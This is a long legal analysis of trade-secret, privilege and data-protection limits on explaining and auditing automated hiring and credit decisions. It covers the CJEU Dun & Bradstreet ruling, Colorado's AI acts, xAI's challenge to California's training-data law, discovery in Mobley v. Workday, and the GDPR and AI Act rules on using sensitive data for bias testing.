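The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what happens when a company answers a request for an explanation by claiming a trade secret. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to such information about automated decisions.

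The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight when calculating her score. In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had been produced, and that the company had not properly justified withholding the rest. The decision became final, but the company supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough.

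CK went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert listed the personal data behind the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment used against her had led to a refusal.

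The administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise or intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from the duty. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it had reported to CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

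The Court held that a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information. Staff of a data protection authority have a duty of professional secrecy, so giving them the information does not make it public.

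As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. It left the Austrian court to decide what CK should receive.

The judgment helps people in CK's position considerably, because a company can no longer end the matter by asserting secrecy and the person learns enough to contest the decision. An explanation may also reveal direct discrimination. The expert gave sex as an example of the data behind CK's score. If changing only CK's sex in the data would have changed the result, a truthful explanation of the kind the Court suggested would show it.

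An explanation of one person's result would not show disparate impact. Even if all 237 women turned down in the earlier hiring example compared their explanations, they could not calculate an impact ratio without other applicants' results. The scores the expert requested would have been more useful for an audit because they would have included other people's results, but the Court did not give CK a right to see them. An authority or court must carry out the same balancing for other people's personal data, and might decide to withhold it from her.

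The right is also narrower than an audit would need. The judgment concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An employer whose recruiters genuinely consider each application alongside the model's grade could still argue that the right does not apply.

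A person who receives only an explanation has to trust it. Dun & Bradstreet's first account did not match the result, which CK could tell only because the operator had refused her. A smaller error could have gone unnoticed. An authority or court that receives the underlying material can check the explanation, but its task in such a case is to decide what one person may see, not to compare how the model treats different groups.

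### Colorado's two statutes

Colorado has passed two laws on automated decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and healthcare. Both exempt trade secrets, but the newer law gives officials much less access to what companies withhold from the public.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Vendors would have had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination. Most deployers would have had to assess each system at least once a year and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. Companies could have left trade secrets out of these disclosures, but a deployer that withheld something from a consumer would have had to say so and give a basis for withholding it.

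The 2024 act also let the attorney general demand a vendor's documentation and a deployer's impact assessments, and the trade-secret exemptions did not apply to these demands. Companies could mark material as a trade secret, and the public could not obtain it under the state's open-records law. Disclosure to the attorney general did not waive attorney-client privilege. The attorney general could demand only documents, not access to query the model, but those documents would have included the deployer's own analysis of discrimination risks.

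The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued in April, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (Mayer Brown, 2026).

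The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is mainly about giving people notice:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by vendors and deployers | None of its own; other anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| What vendors tell deployers | Includes how they tested for discrimination | Intended uses, categories of training data, and known limitations and risks |
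| Deployer's impact assessment | At least once a year | None |
| If a deployer withholds a trade secret | Must tell the consumer and give a basis | Must tell the consumer |
| Attorney general's access | Express power to demand documentation and impact assessments in confidence | No equivalent power in the act |

Under the new act, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the model's role and explain how the person can request more information. That information includes the model's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer has to provide only what the vendor has supplied, and the vendor may protect its trade secrets. A rejected applicant could therefore receive an incomplete answer because of a trade secret claim that neither the applicant nor the employer could check.

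People can also ask for human review of an adverse decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the model's output, but has no right to its source code, weights or other trade secrets. This gives the reviewer a basis for reconsidering one case.

Under Dun & Bradstreet, a company that wants to withhold an explanation must show the material to an authority or a court. Neither Colorado act has such a procedure, so the company makes the initial judgement itself. The attorney general can investigate suspected violations under the state's general consumer-protection law, but would need some reason to suspect that a claim of secrecy was false. A reason given to the consumer might raise that suspicion, but the new act does not require the company to give one.

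The new act is stricter about contracts between vendors and deployers. Both can be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided between them, and a clause that shifts one party's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other is generally void. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their vendor contracts immediately. A vendor that can no longer pass this liability to its customers has more reason to test its model, although the act does not require it to share the results.

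The act fully covers hiring. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires if those notices also contain the information Colorado requires. Most healthcare providers and health insurers are exempt from the main duties except as employers, but they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology and explain how a model contributed to decisions about financial assistance.

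The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that a hearing on the proposed rules was set for 26 October. xAI's lawsuit was then continuing, and enforcement was still suspended.

### Forced disclosure as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that this protection extends to trade secrets. Monsanto had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when assessing rival products.

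Whether this took Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted in those years, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. There was no taking of data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because Monsanto then knew the conditions and chose to seek approval anyway. There was also no taking of data submitted before 1972, because the law did not yet guarantee confidentiality. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only claim compensation, not have the law blocked.

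xAI uses this doctrine against California's law, which has no exemption for trade secrets, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Under Assembly Bill 2013, developers must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information. The law calls for a "high-level summary" but does not specify how detailed it must be, according to the Institute for Law & AI. None of the twelve topics is a bias test. California argues that the summaries can still help people judge where a system's biases might come from.

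On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. xAI had made its takings claim only as applied to itself, so it had to show that its own secrets were at risk. The judge found the claim too abstract, PPC Land reports, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to Lawfare, xAI had not shown that the high-level disclosures threatened any actual trade secret. The judge also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but that is not enough for an injunction.

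Jones Walker suggests that the law's timing could strengthen xAI's takings claim. The law passed in September 2024 but covers systems released since January 2022, whose developers had no warning that they would have to describe their data. By the same reasoning, a law that announces an audit requirement before a vendor builds its model is easier to defend.

However, advance notice may not be enough. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could publish. The companies knew the condition when they sold cigarettes there. According to the lead opinion, permission to sell a lawful product was not a special benefit that the state could offer in exchange for a secret.

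In both Monsanto and Philip Morris, the government could make the secret public. A confidential audit would reveal nothing to competitors, so the vendor's secret would keep most of its value. The vendor would have to argue that the auditor's access alone takes its property, which is a much harder claim. If the vendor succeeded, the state could still require the audit by paying compensation.

xAI's free-speech claim could have wider consequences. The company argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and a state cannot cure that violation with compensation. The argument does not depend on trade secrecy either, so a similar one could be made against the impact ratios that New York City requires employers to publish. Judge Bernal treated the California summaries as probably commercial speech, which receives less protection, and found that xAI was not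 likely to win on this ground. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports an even more relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about products.

The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still had to publish their summaries.

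## Privileged tests and customer-owned data in discrimination lawsuits

Trade secrecy alone seldom keeps evidence out of a US lawsuit. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests. The judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see commercially sensitive material and how they may use it. Under a typical order, only outside lawyers and approved experts may read the most sensitive documents. Experts often have to read source code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and may print only short portions. A judge could let an expert run a hiring model on similar terms, because the federal rules allow a party to ask to test an item as well as copy it.

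Two other rules can keep evidence even from plaintiffs who would accept all these restrictions. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. When it applies, the judge does not weigh the plaintiffs' need for the evidence against the harm of disclosure, as the judge would for a trade secret. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday has used both rules successfully in Mobley v. Workday.

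Few other cases have tested these rules on hiring software. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Experts suggest that lawsuits are rare because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, and because suing over new technology is complicated.

### The claims against Workday

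Workday does not employ the people its software screens, so the plaintiffs needed another basis for holding it liable. In July 2024, District Judge Rita Lin accepted as plausible the claim that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains the limit Lin set. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the software takes no part in the decision. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

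The age collective of May 2025 takes the same approach. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it covers people aged forty and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if Workday passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Workday objected that applicants' qualifications and employers' settings varied too much for a joint case. Judge Lin replied that the whole group shared one question, whether the AI has a disparate impact on older applicants. Her decision was preliminary, and Workday could ask her to break up the collective after the evidence had been gathered.

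To find the members, the plaintiffs proposed letting applicants pick employers from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday said this would harm its competitive position. HR Dive reported that in August 2025 the judge instead had Workday give a third-party administrator a list of the customers that had switched on AI features, so the administrator could check who was eligible. Courts routinely use protective orders to reach compromises like this.

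Derek Mobley and three other named plaintiffs now allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the latest ruling on the claims, from 22 June 2026, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Judge Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed a claim that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

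### Why the bias tests stayed private

In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to produce its bias-testing code, data and results. On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler agreed that the tests were relevant but held that privilege protected them.

The plaintiffs relied on Upjohn v. United States, in which the Supreme Court held in 1981 that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. They argued that data scientists had written the code and that involving a lawyer could not turn technical work into legal advice. Workday answered with a sworn statement from one of its own lawyers. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, the lawyer said that lawyers had chosen the test data, that the purpose of the tests was legal advice, and that no regulator had received the results.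 Judge Beeler applied a 2004 ruling from Georgia that separates raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. Those choices are privileged because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

Lawyers' involvement does not always make material privileged. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the ruling with one in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where a court refused privilege for a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs. The court considered it a business document even though counsel had apparently helped make it.

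The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing test data for Spotlight, another of its tools, to an outside auditor. The judge rejected the argument. However, *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick* (Gafni, 2026) notes that Workday did not claim privilege over a 2023 Spotlight audit that an outside consultant carried out under New York City's hiring law. On 24 June Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling, which does not bind other courts.

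### Whether privilege encourages honest testing

A vendor that tests its model and finds an impact ratio of 0.70 has evidence that a plaintiff would want. If the vendor had to hand over the result, its lawyers might advise it not to test, or to run only tests it expected to pass. Privilege reduces the fear of disclosure, and a vendor that finds a problem can fix it before the model rejects more applicants.

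It is unclear how much testing depends on this protection, because vendors have other reasons to test. Customers ask about bias, some laws require audits, and an undetected fault can lead to greater liability. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court in Mobley, used similar reasoning in Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises (1992). It refused to let a shipping company withhold routine safety reviews under a proposed privilege for self-criticism, partly because companies have many other incentives to conduct them.

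Attorney-client privilege also limits the good that a private test can do, because protecting the results means letting few people learn from them. Workday's claim of privilege succeeded partly because only people who needed the results for legal advice could see them, and Favro advises other companies to restrict access similarly. A vendor's lawyers can still tell engineers to change the model, but the vendor risks losing the privilege if it circulates the results among its engineers or shows them to employers deciding whether to buy.

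The vendor can tell customers that it tests for bias without saying what it measured or found. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it cites favourable results in its defence, so Workday cannot safely tell a jury that its tools passed while withholding the data. This limits what the company can say in court, but an employer reading the fact sheet still cannot check its claims about testing. Privilege makes more sense for a lawyer's assessment of legal risk than for selection rates, and US credit law comes closer to making that distinction.

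In 1996 Congress created a separate privilege for lenders that voluntarily test their own compliance with fair-lending law. It appears in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details:

| | Attorney-client privilege, as applied in Mobley | Lenders' self-test privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | Lawyers choose the data in order to give legal advice | The test creates information that loan files and other business records do not contain |
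| Statistics from past decisions | Can be privileged | Not privileged |
| If the test finds a problem | No duty to correct it | The lender must take corrective action if a violation is more likely than not |
| Method and scope of the test | Can be privileged | Not privileged |
| Public statements | Saying that tests exist does not waive the privilege | Publishing any part of the results does |

A lender that sends matched pairs of testers to apply for loans can claim a privilege to keep the results private, because the test produces new facts. A lender that calculates approval rates by race from its loan files cannot use this privilege. A similar rule for hiring would probably protect the results a vendor gets by submitting invented applications to its model, but not the impact ratios it calculates from real decisions.

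The requirement to correct problems gives the public something in return for the secrecy. But the requirement has a large gap, because Regulation B also lets lenders claim other privileges. A lender could have its lawyers direct the analysis of its loan files and then argue, as Workday did, that attorney-client privilege covers it. Federal employment law has no equivalent self-test privilege.

### Who controls the applicant data

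Since privilege does not protect raw facts, the plaintiffs could in principle collect the applications and results and run their own test. They asked Workday for its customers' data, but Judge Beeler denied that request too.

The dispute centered on a clause in Workday's contracts that lets it disclose customer information when the law requires it. The plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet this condition. But the same contracts let a customer ask a court to block the disclosure, Favro explains, so Judge Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. A year earlier, Judge Lin had relied on the exception for court orders when she concluded that Workday could probably access enough data to notify applicants. In discovery the exception is circular, because it applies only once a court orders disclosure, and under Judge Beeler's reading the court cannot order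 Workday to disclose data that it does not already control.

Rule 34 also covers data in a party's possession, and the applications are on Workday's servers. Judge Lin sent the question of possession back for reconsideration. In July 2026, according to Strydom, the court found that Workday did not possess the data either, because each customer's data is in a separate password-protected account that Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely.

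Contracts can also make data available to plaintiffs. The law firm Sidley describes Westin v. Docusign (2024), in which the same federal court required a company to search text messages on its employees' own phones because their employment agreements gave it a legal right to them. How a vendor drafts its contracts can therefore affect what future plaintiffs will get from it. For this reason, Favro suggests terms that limit a company's rights over customer data. Such terms also have an innocent purpose, since employers do not want a supplier browsing their applicants' files.

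The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers. Maatman and colleagues report that some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to go to Workday, and that Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together. The employers' answer looks weak. Sidley notes that in Mickelson v. PGA Tour (2022), a judge in the same court ordered golfers who were not parties to the lawsuit to collect records held by their sports agents, because the golfers controlled those records. An employer that owns its data and can log in to its account controls that data at least as clearly.

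Even so, the plaintiffs have to approach employers one by one, and each can object to the burden of producing records. One employer's records may not be enough. In the earlier example, 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women advanced, a gap that chance could easily explain. If ten employers had the same results, the combined figures would be 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, and a gap that wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Workday, which has the model, is not allowed to combine these records, and the employers cannot see each other's.

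The plaintiffs' lawyers made their position worse by starting late. The *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the lawyers received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not subpoenaed anyone by mid-January. Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

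Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own workforce filings, which she considered relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. According to CDF Labor Law, she also pointed out that imperfect statistics still have some value as evidence of disparate impact.

### The evidence before the March 2027 hearing

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up and opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring the race, sex, age and disability claims as nationwide class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and gave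 no opinion on what caused the rejections.

If that account is right, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove their case, but it is not evidence that the tools are fair. Records that could show whether the AI scored a particular applicant are in the customer accounts that the court would not order Workday to open. However, the plaintiffs could have pursued the employers sooner.

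Workday also compares employers that used the disputed features with employers that did not. In the plaintiffs' declarations, applicants describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that rejection alone is poor evidence that the AI was responsible. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their experiences would look alike whether or not the tools discriminate. A useful comparison would measure the gap in results between older and younger applicants at employers that enabled a feature and at employers that did not. That requires the ages and results of everyone who applied.

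On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear both motions, which concern who may sue together. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

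## Whether an auditor may use race, sex or health data

An auditor can learn little from a company's decisions without knowing which group each person belongs to. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, describe an employer in the EU whose model may be rejecting applicants of a certain ethnicity without the employer intending it. To check, the employer needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, but it often doesn't, and the GDPR in principle forbids it to use that information.

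### The ban in Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data. This means data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. The category also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and calculating with data, so the ban covers an audit as well as a hiring decision.

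The GDPR's list of special categories only partly matches discrimination law. EU directives forbid discrimination on six grounds, four of which are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so an EU employer can compare the results of men and women, or of older and younger applicants, under the GDPR's general rules, which still require a lawful basis and a clear purpose. But it needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 to make the same comparison by ethnicity.

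Explicit consent is the most obvious option. Consent is valid only if people give it freely, and van Bekkum thinks a company often cannot obtain this because it has so much more power than the person it is asking. A job applicant or borrower may fear that refusing will look bad. People can also withdraw consent later.

Data collected with valid consent can still be misleading when applicants' willingness to answer depends on their result. Suppose a model advances 150 of 500 applicants from the ethnic majority (30%) and 40 of 200 from a minority (20%), an impact ratio of 0.67. After announcing the results, the employer asks everyone to state their ethnicity. Successful and unsuccessful majority applicants answer at the same rate, but among minority applicants, 80% of the successful ones answer and 50% of the unsuccessful ones do. In the employer's records, 32 of 112 minority applicants advanced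 (29%), which raises the impact ratio to 0.95.

The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, though not consent, so an employer cannot invoke it merely because fighting discrimination is in the public interest. The law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed companies to use special category data to correct bias in AI systems. The United Kingdom, outside the EU, has a broader provision in its Data Protection Act 2018, which lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity.

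Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness versus privacy* also mentions an exception for scientific research that meets recognised ethical standards. This exception too depends on EU or national law, and it suits a university studying hiring models better than a lender checking its own product. A further exception, for legal claims, can help the parties to a discrimination case, but a company that tests its model routinely, when no dispute is expected, would struggle to rely on it.

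### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU's AI Act supplied the law that the public-interest exception requires. Article 10(5) of the original version, adopted in 2024, let vendors of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those for hiring and credit scoring.

Van Bekkum found this permission too narrow. It covered only vendors, and only the data they used to develop a system, so nobody could rely on it to monitor a model in use. A vendor in Greece might rent a hiring system to an employer in the Netherlands without knowing how the employer would use it or who would apply. The employer would know both but would have no permission to use data on the applicants' ethnicity.

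*It's complicated* (2025) notes that the exception also excluded systems outside the high-risk list. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze could and must change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum explains that the exception would not have covered the data Breeze's developer needed, because a dating app is not high-risk. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had pointed out the same limit in the first draft, and added that data brokers could not use the exception to collect sensitive data on a vendor's behalf.

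Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a on 27 July. The first paragraph of Article 4a repeats the permission for vendors of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of those systems and to vendors and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The Dutch employer and Breeze can now both use the permission if they meet its conditions.

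The European Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the German text of the proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the aim was to make it easier for vendors and deployers to comply with data-protection law. The Commission also wanted to relax the legal test for using special category data from "strictly necessary", as Article 10(5) required, to "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for other systems.

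*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, issued on 20 January 2026, supported the extension in principle. It came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They wrote that using such data carries risks, but that a biased system may put more people at risk, and that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might do harm. They wanted strict necessity restored for everyone and, for systems that are not high-risk, the permission limited to biases with sufficiently serious effects. They also thought the draft left it unclear whether deployers would have a duty to look for bias.

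The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, as Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The two institutions restored the strict necessity requirement in both paragraphs. They limited the new permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but added no separate threshold of seriousness. The regulation's preamble mentions tools that score applications for public permits as an example of systems that are not high-risk but may still need testing.

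The second paragraph of Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias, so an employer or bank that only uses a model may test it under that article but does not have to. Vendors of high-risk systems do have to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias under Article 10. That duty begins on 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 4a already applies so that vendors can prepare.

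Anyone relying on an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR also needs a lawful basis under Article 6. For vendors, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because the AI Act requires them to look for bias. Deployers cannot easily rely on this basis, because Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. A private employer would probably have to claim a legitimate interest in testing. Applicants can object, and if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

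Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects further changes to the way the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. One proposal would add an exception for AI development to Article 9 of the GDPR. It would do little for auditors, because developers would have to remove any special category data they found in their datasets, or protect it if removal took disproportionate effort. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2605070015*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, quotes this requirement.

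### Strict necessity and the six conditions

The Court of Justice has applied the test of strict necessity in earlier data-protection cases. In Schecke (2010), it found that publishing the names of farm-subsidy recipients was unnecessary because less intrusive measures could have served the purpose. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), it faulted a law on storing communications data for lacking precise limits. Van Bekkum infers that a company must decide in advance which biases it is looking for and how it will measure them. If a sample of people is enough, the company should not collect data on everyone.

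The smaller the group, the larger the sample that is strictly necessary. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 people per group gave a margin of error of 3.8 points, so a lender with 500,000 applications could measure a large gap without learning every applicant's ethnicity. But if a minority makes up 5% of applicants, the lender has to ask roughly 20,000 randomly chosen applicants for their ethnicity to find 1,000 members of that minority, even if everyone answers.

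Article 4a then sets six conditions, all of which apply to vendors and deployers alike:

| Condition | What the company must ensure | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The company has to consider alternatives first |
| (b) | Technical limits on reuse, and up-to-date security such as pseudonymisation | A code replaces each person's name |
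| (c) | Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the company documents it | Analysts can see the data, but recruiters should not |
| (d) | No other party receives or accesses the data | An outside auditor may be excluded |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | Nobody can repeat the audit later on the same data |
| (f) | Records explain why the data was strictly necessary and other data was not enough | A regulator can check the reasoning |

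In experiments by Zaccour and colleagues, synthetic records hid large disparities, which should help companies satisfy condition (a). Generating representative synthetic records also requires a sample of real sensitive data, as van Bekkum notes. But anonymised totals performed much better in those experiments. If a national statistics office could link a lender's decisions to the office's ethnicity records and return totals, the lender would find it harder to justify collecting ethnicity data itself.

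Statistics about the general population are a poor substitute for data about the people a model assessed. Van Bekkum discusses an audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants, which used a model to look for fraud. Public figures gave ethnicity by postcode, but they covered everyone in an area, and the students who had received grants were probably not typical of their neighbours.

Condition (e) protects people whose data a company holds, but the deletion it requires removes evidence. Suppose an employer measures an impact ratio of 0.95 by ethnicity, closes the audit and deletes the data. A rejected applicant who sues two years later can see the ratio but cannot check whether the employer calculated it correctly. The condition also makes continuous monitoring difficult. An employer whose applicants change from year to year may have to collect new data for each test and justify the collection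 each time.

### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

Condition (d) prohibits special category data from being "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The European Parliament's version of May 2023 included a ban on sending the data to third parties, according to conference slides published by the French data-protection authority, CNIL (2023). Lawmakers kept condition (d) when they replaced Article 10(5). Article 4a gives permission only to vendors and deployers, so an auditing firm has to work under its client's permission, which condition (d) may prevent.

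A bank may have lawfully recorded the ethnicity of 20,000 loan applicants and want an outside firm to test its credit model. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) reads the condition as an outright bar on sharing such data with outside researchers, even though the GDPR's general rules would allow it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues offer some support in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), where a checklist for hiring systems, written with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, lists auditors among the outsiders from whom a company should keep the data. Van Bekkum more cautiously says only that a company's access controls must presumably keep other parties out. The outright bar fits the wording best, because "otherwise accessed" covers looking at data as well as copying it.

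The bank could reply that an auditor working for it is not an "other party". The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Its definition of a "third party" excludes processors. If "other parties" means the same as "third parties", the bank could hire the firm as a processor. Condition (c) allows access by authorised people with a duty of confidentiality, and in their questions about it, Punzi and colleagues assume that some of these people may be outside contractors.

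This reading also has a practical argument behind it. A cloud provider that rents out servers is a processor, so if condition (d) excluded processors, a bank could not keep ethnicity data on rented servers, which lawmakers probably did not intend. However, they wrote "other parties" when the GDPR's defined term was available, and there is little direct support for the processor reading. The processor role also suits an auditor poorly. An auditor that decides what to test and how may count as a controller, while one that only follows the bank's instructions is not very independent.

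The safest arrangement is for the auditor to send the bank a program. The bank runs it on its own system and returns only totals, such as approval rates by ethnic group. Punzi and colleagues quote recital 69 of the AI Act, which favours technology that brings algorithms to the data so that nobody has to transmit or copy the raw records. If the groups are large, the totals identify no one and are not personal data, so the auditor should be able to receive them even under the outright bar. An auditor who reads individual records in the bank's office has still accessed them.

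Under this arrangement, the auditor must trust the bank to run the program on complete and genuine records. The auditor can compare the number of applications with the bank's other reports, but cannot inspect the ethnicity entries for errors or suspicious gaps. Zaccour and colleagues recommend giving auditors secure access to real records. EU law can allow this for data on sex and age, but such access is legally doubtful for ethnicity and health data that a company collected under Article 4a.

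Whether an auditor may use race, sex or health data is unsettled. The joint opinion of January 2026 does not address the question in its discussion of Article 4a, and the new regulation's preamble says only that the old conditions carry over. The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, which will cover bias detection. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the two bodies could adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

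Condition (d) also limits what companies can share with each other. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.70 by ethnicity can tell its vendor the figure, but probably cannot hand over the records that would help the vendor find the cause. Ten small employers that each have too few applicants to audit alone could not pool their ethnicity data either, although they could add up their totals.

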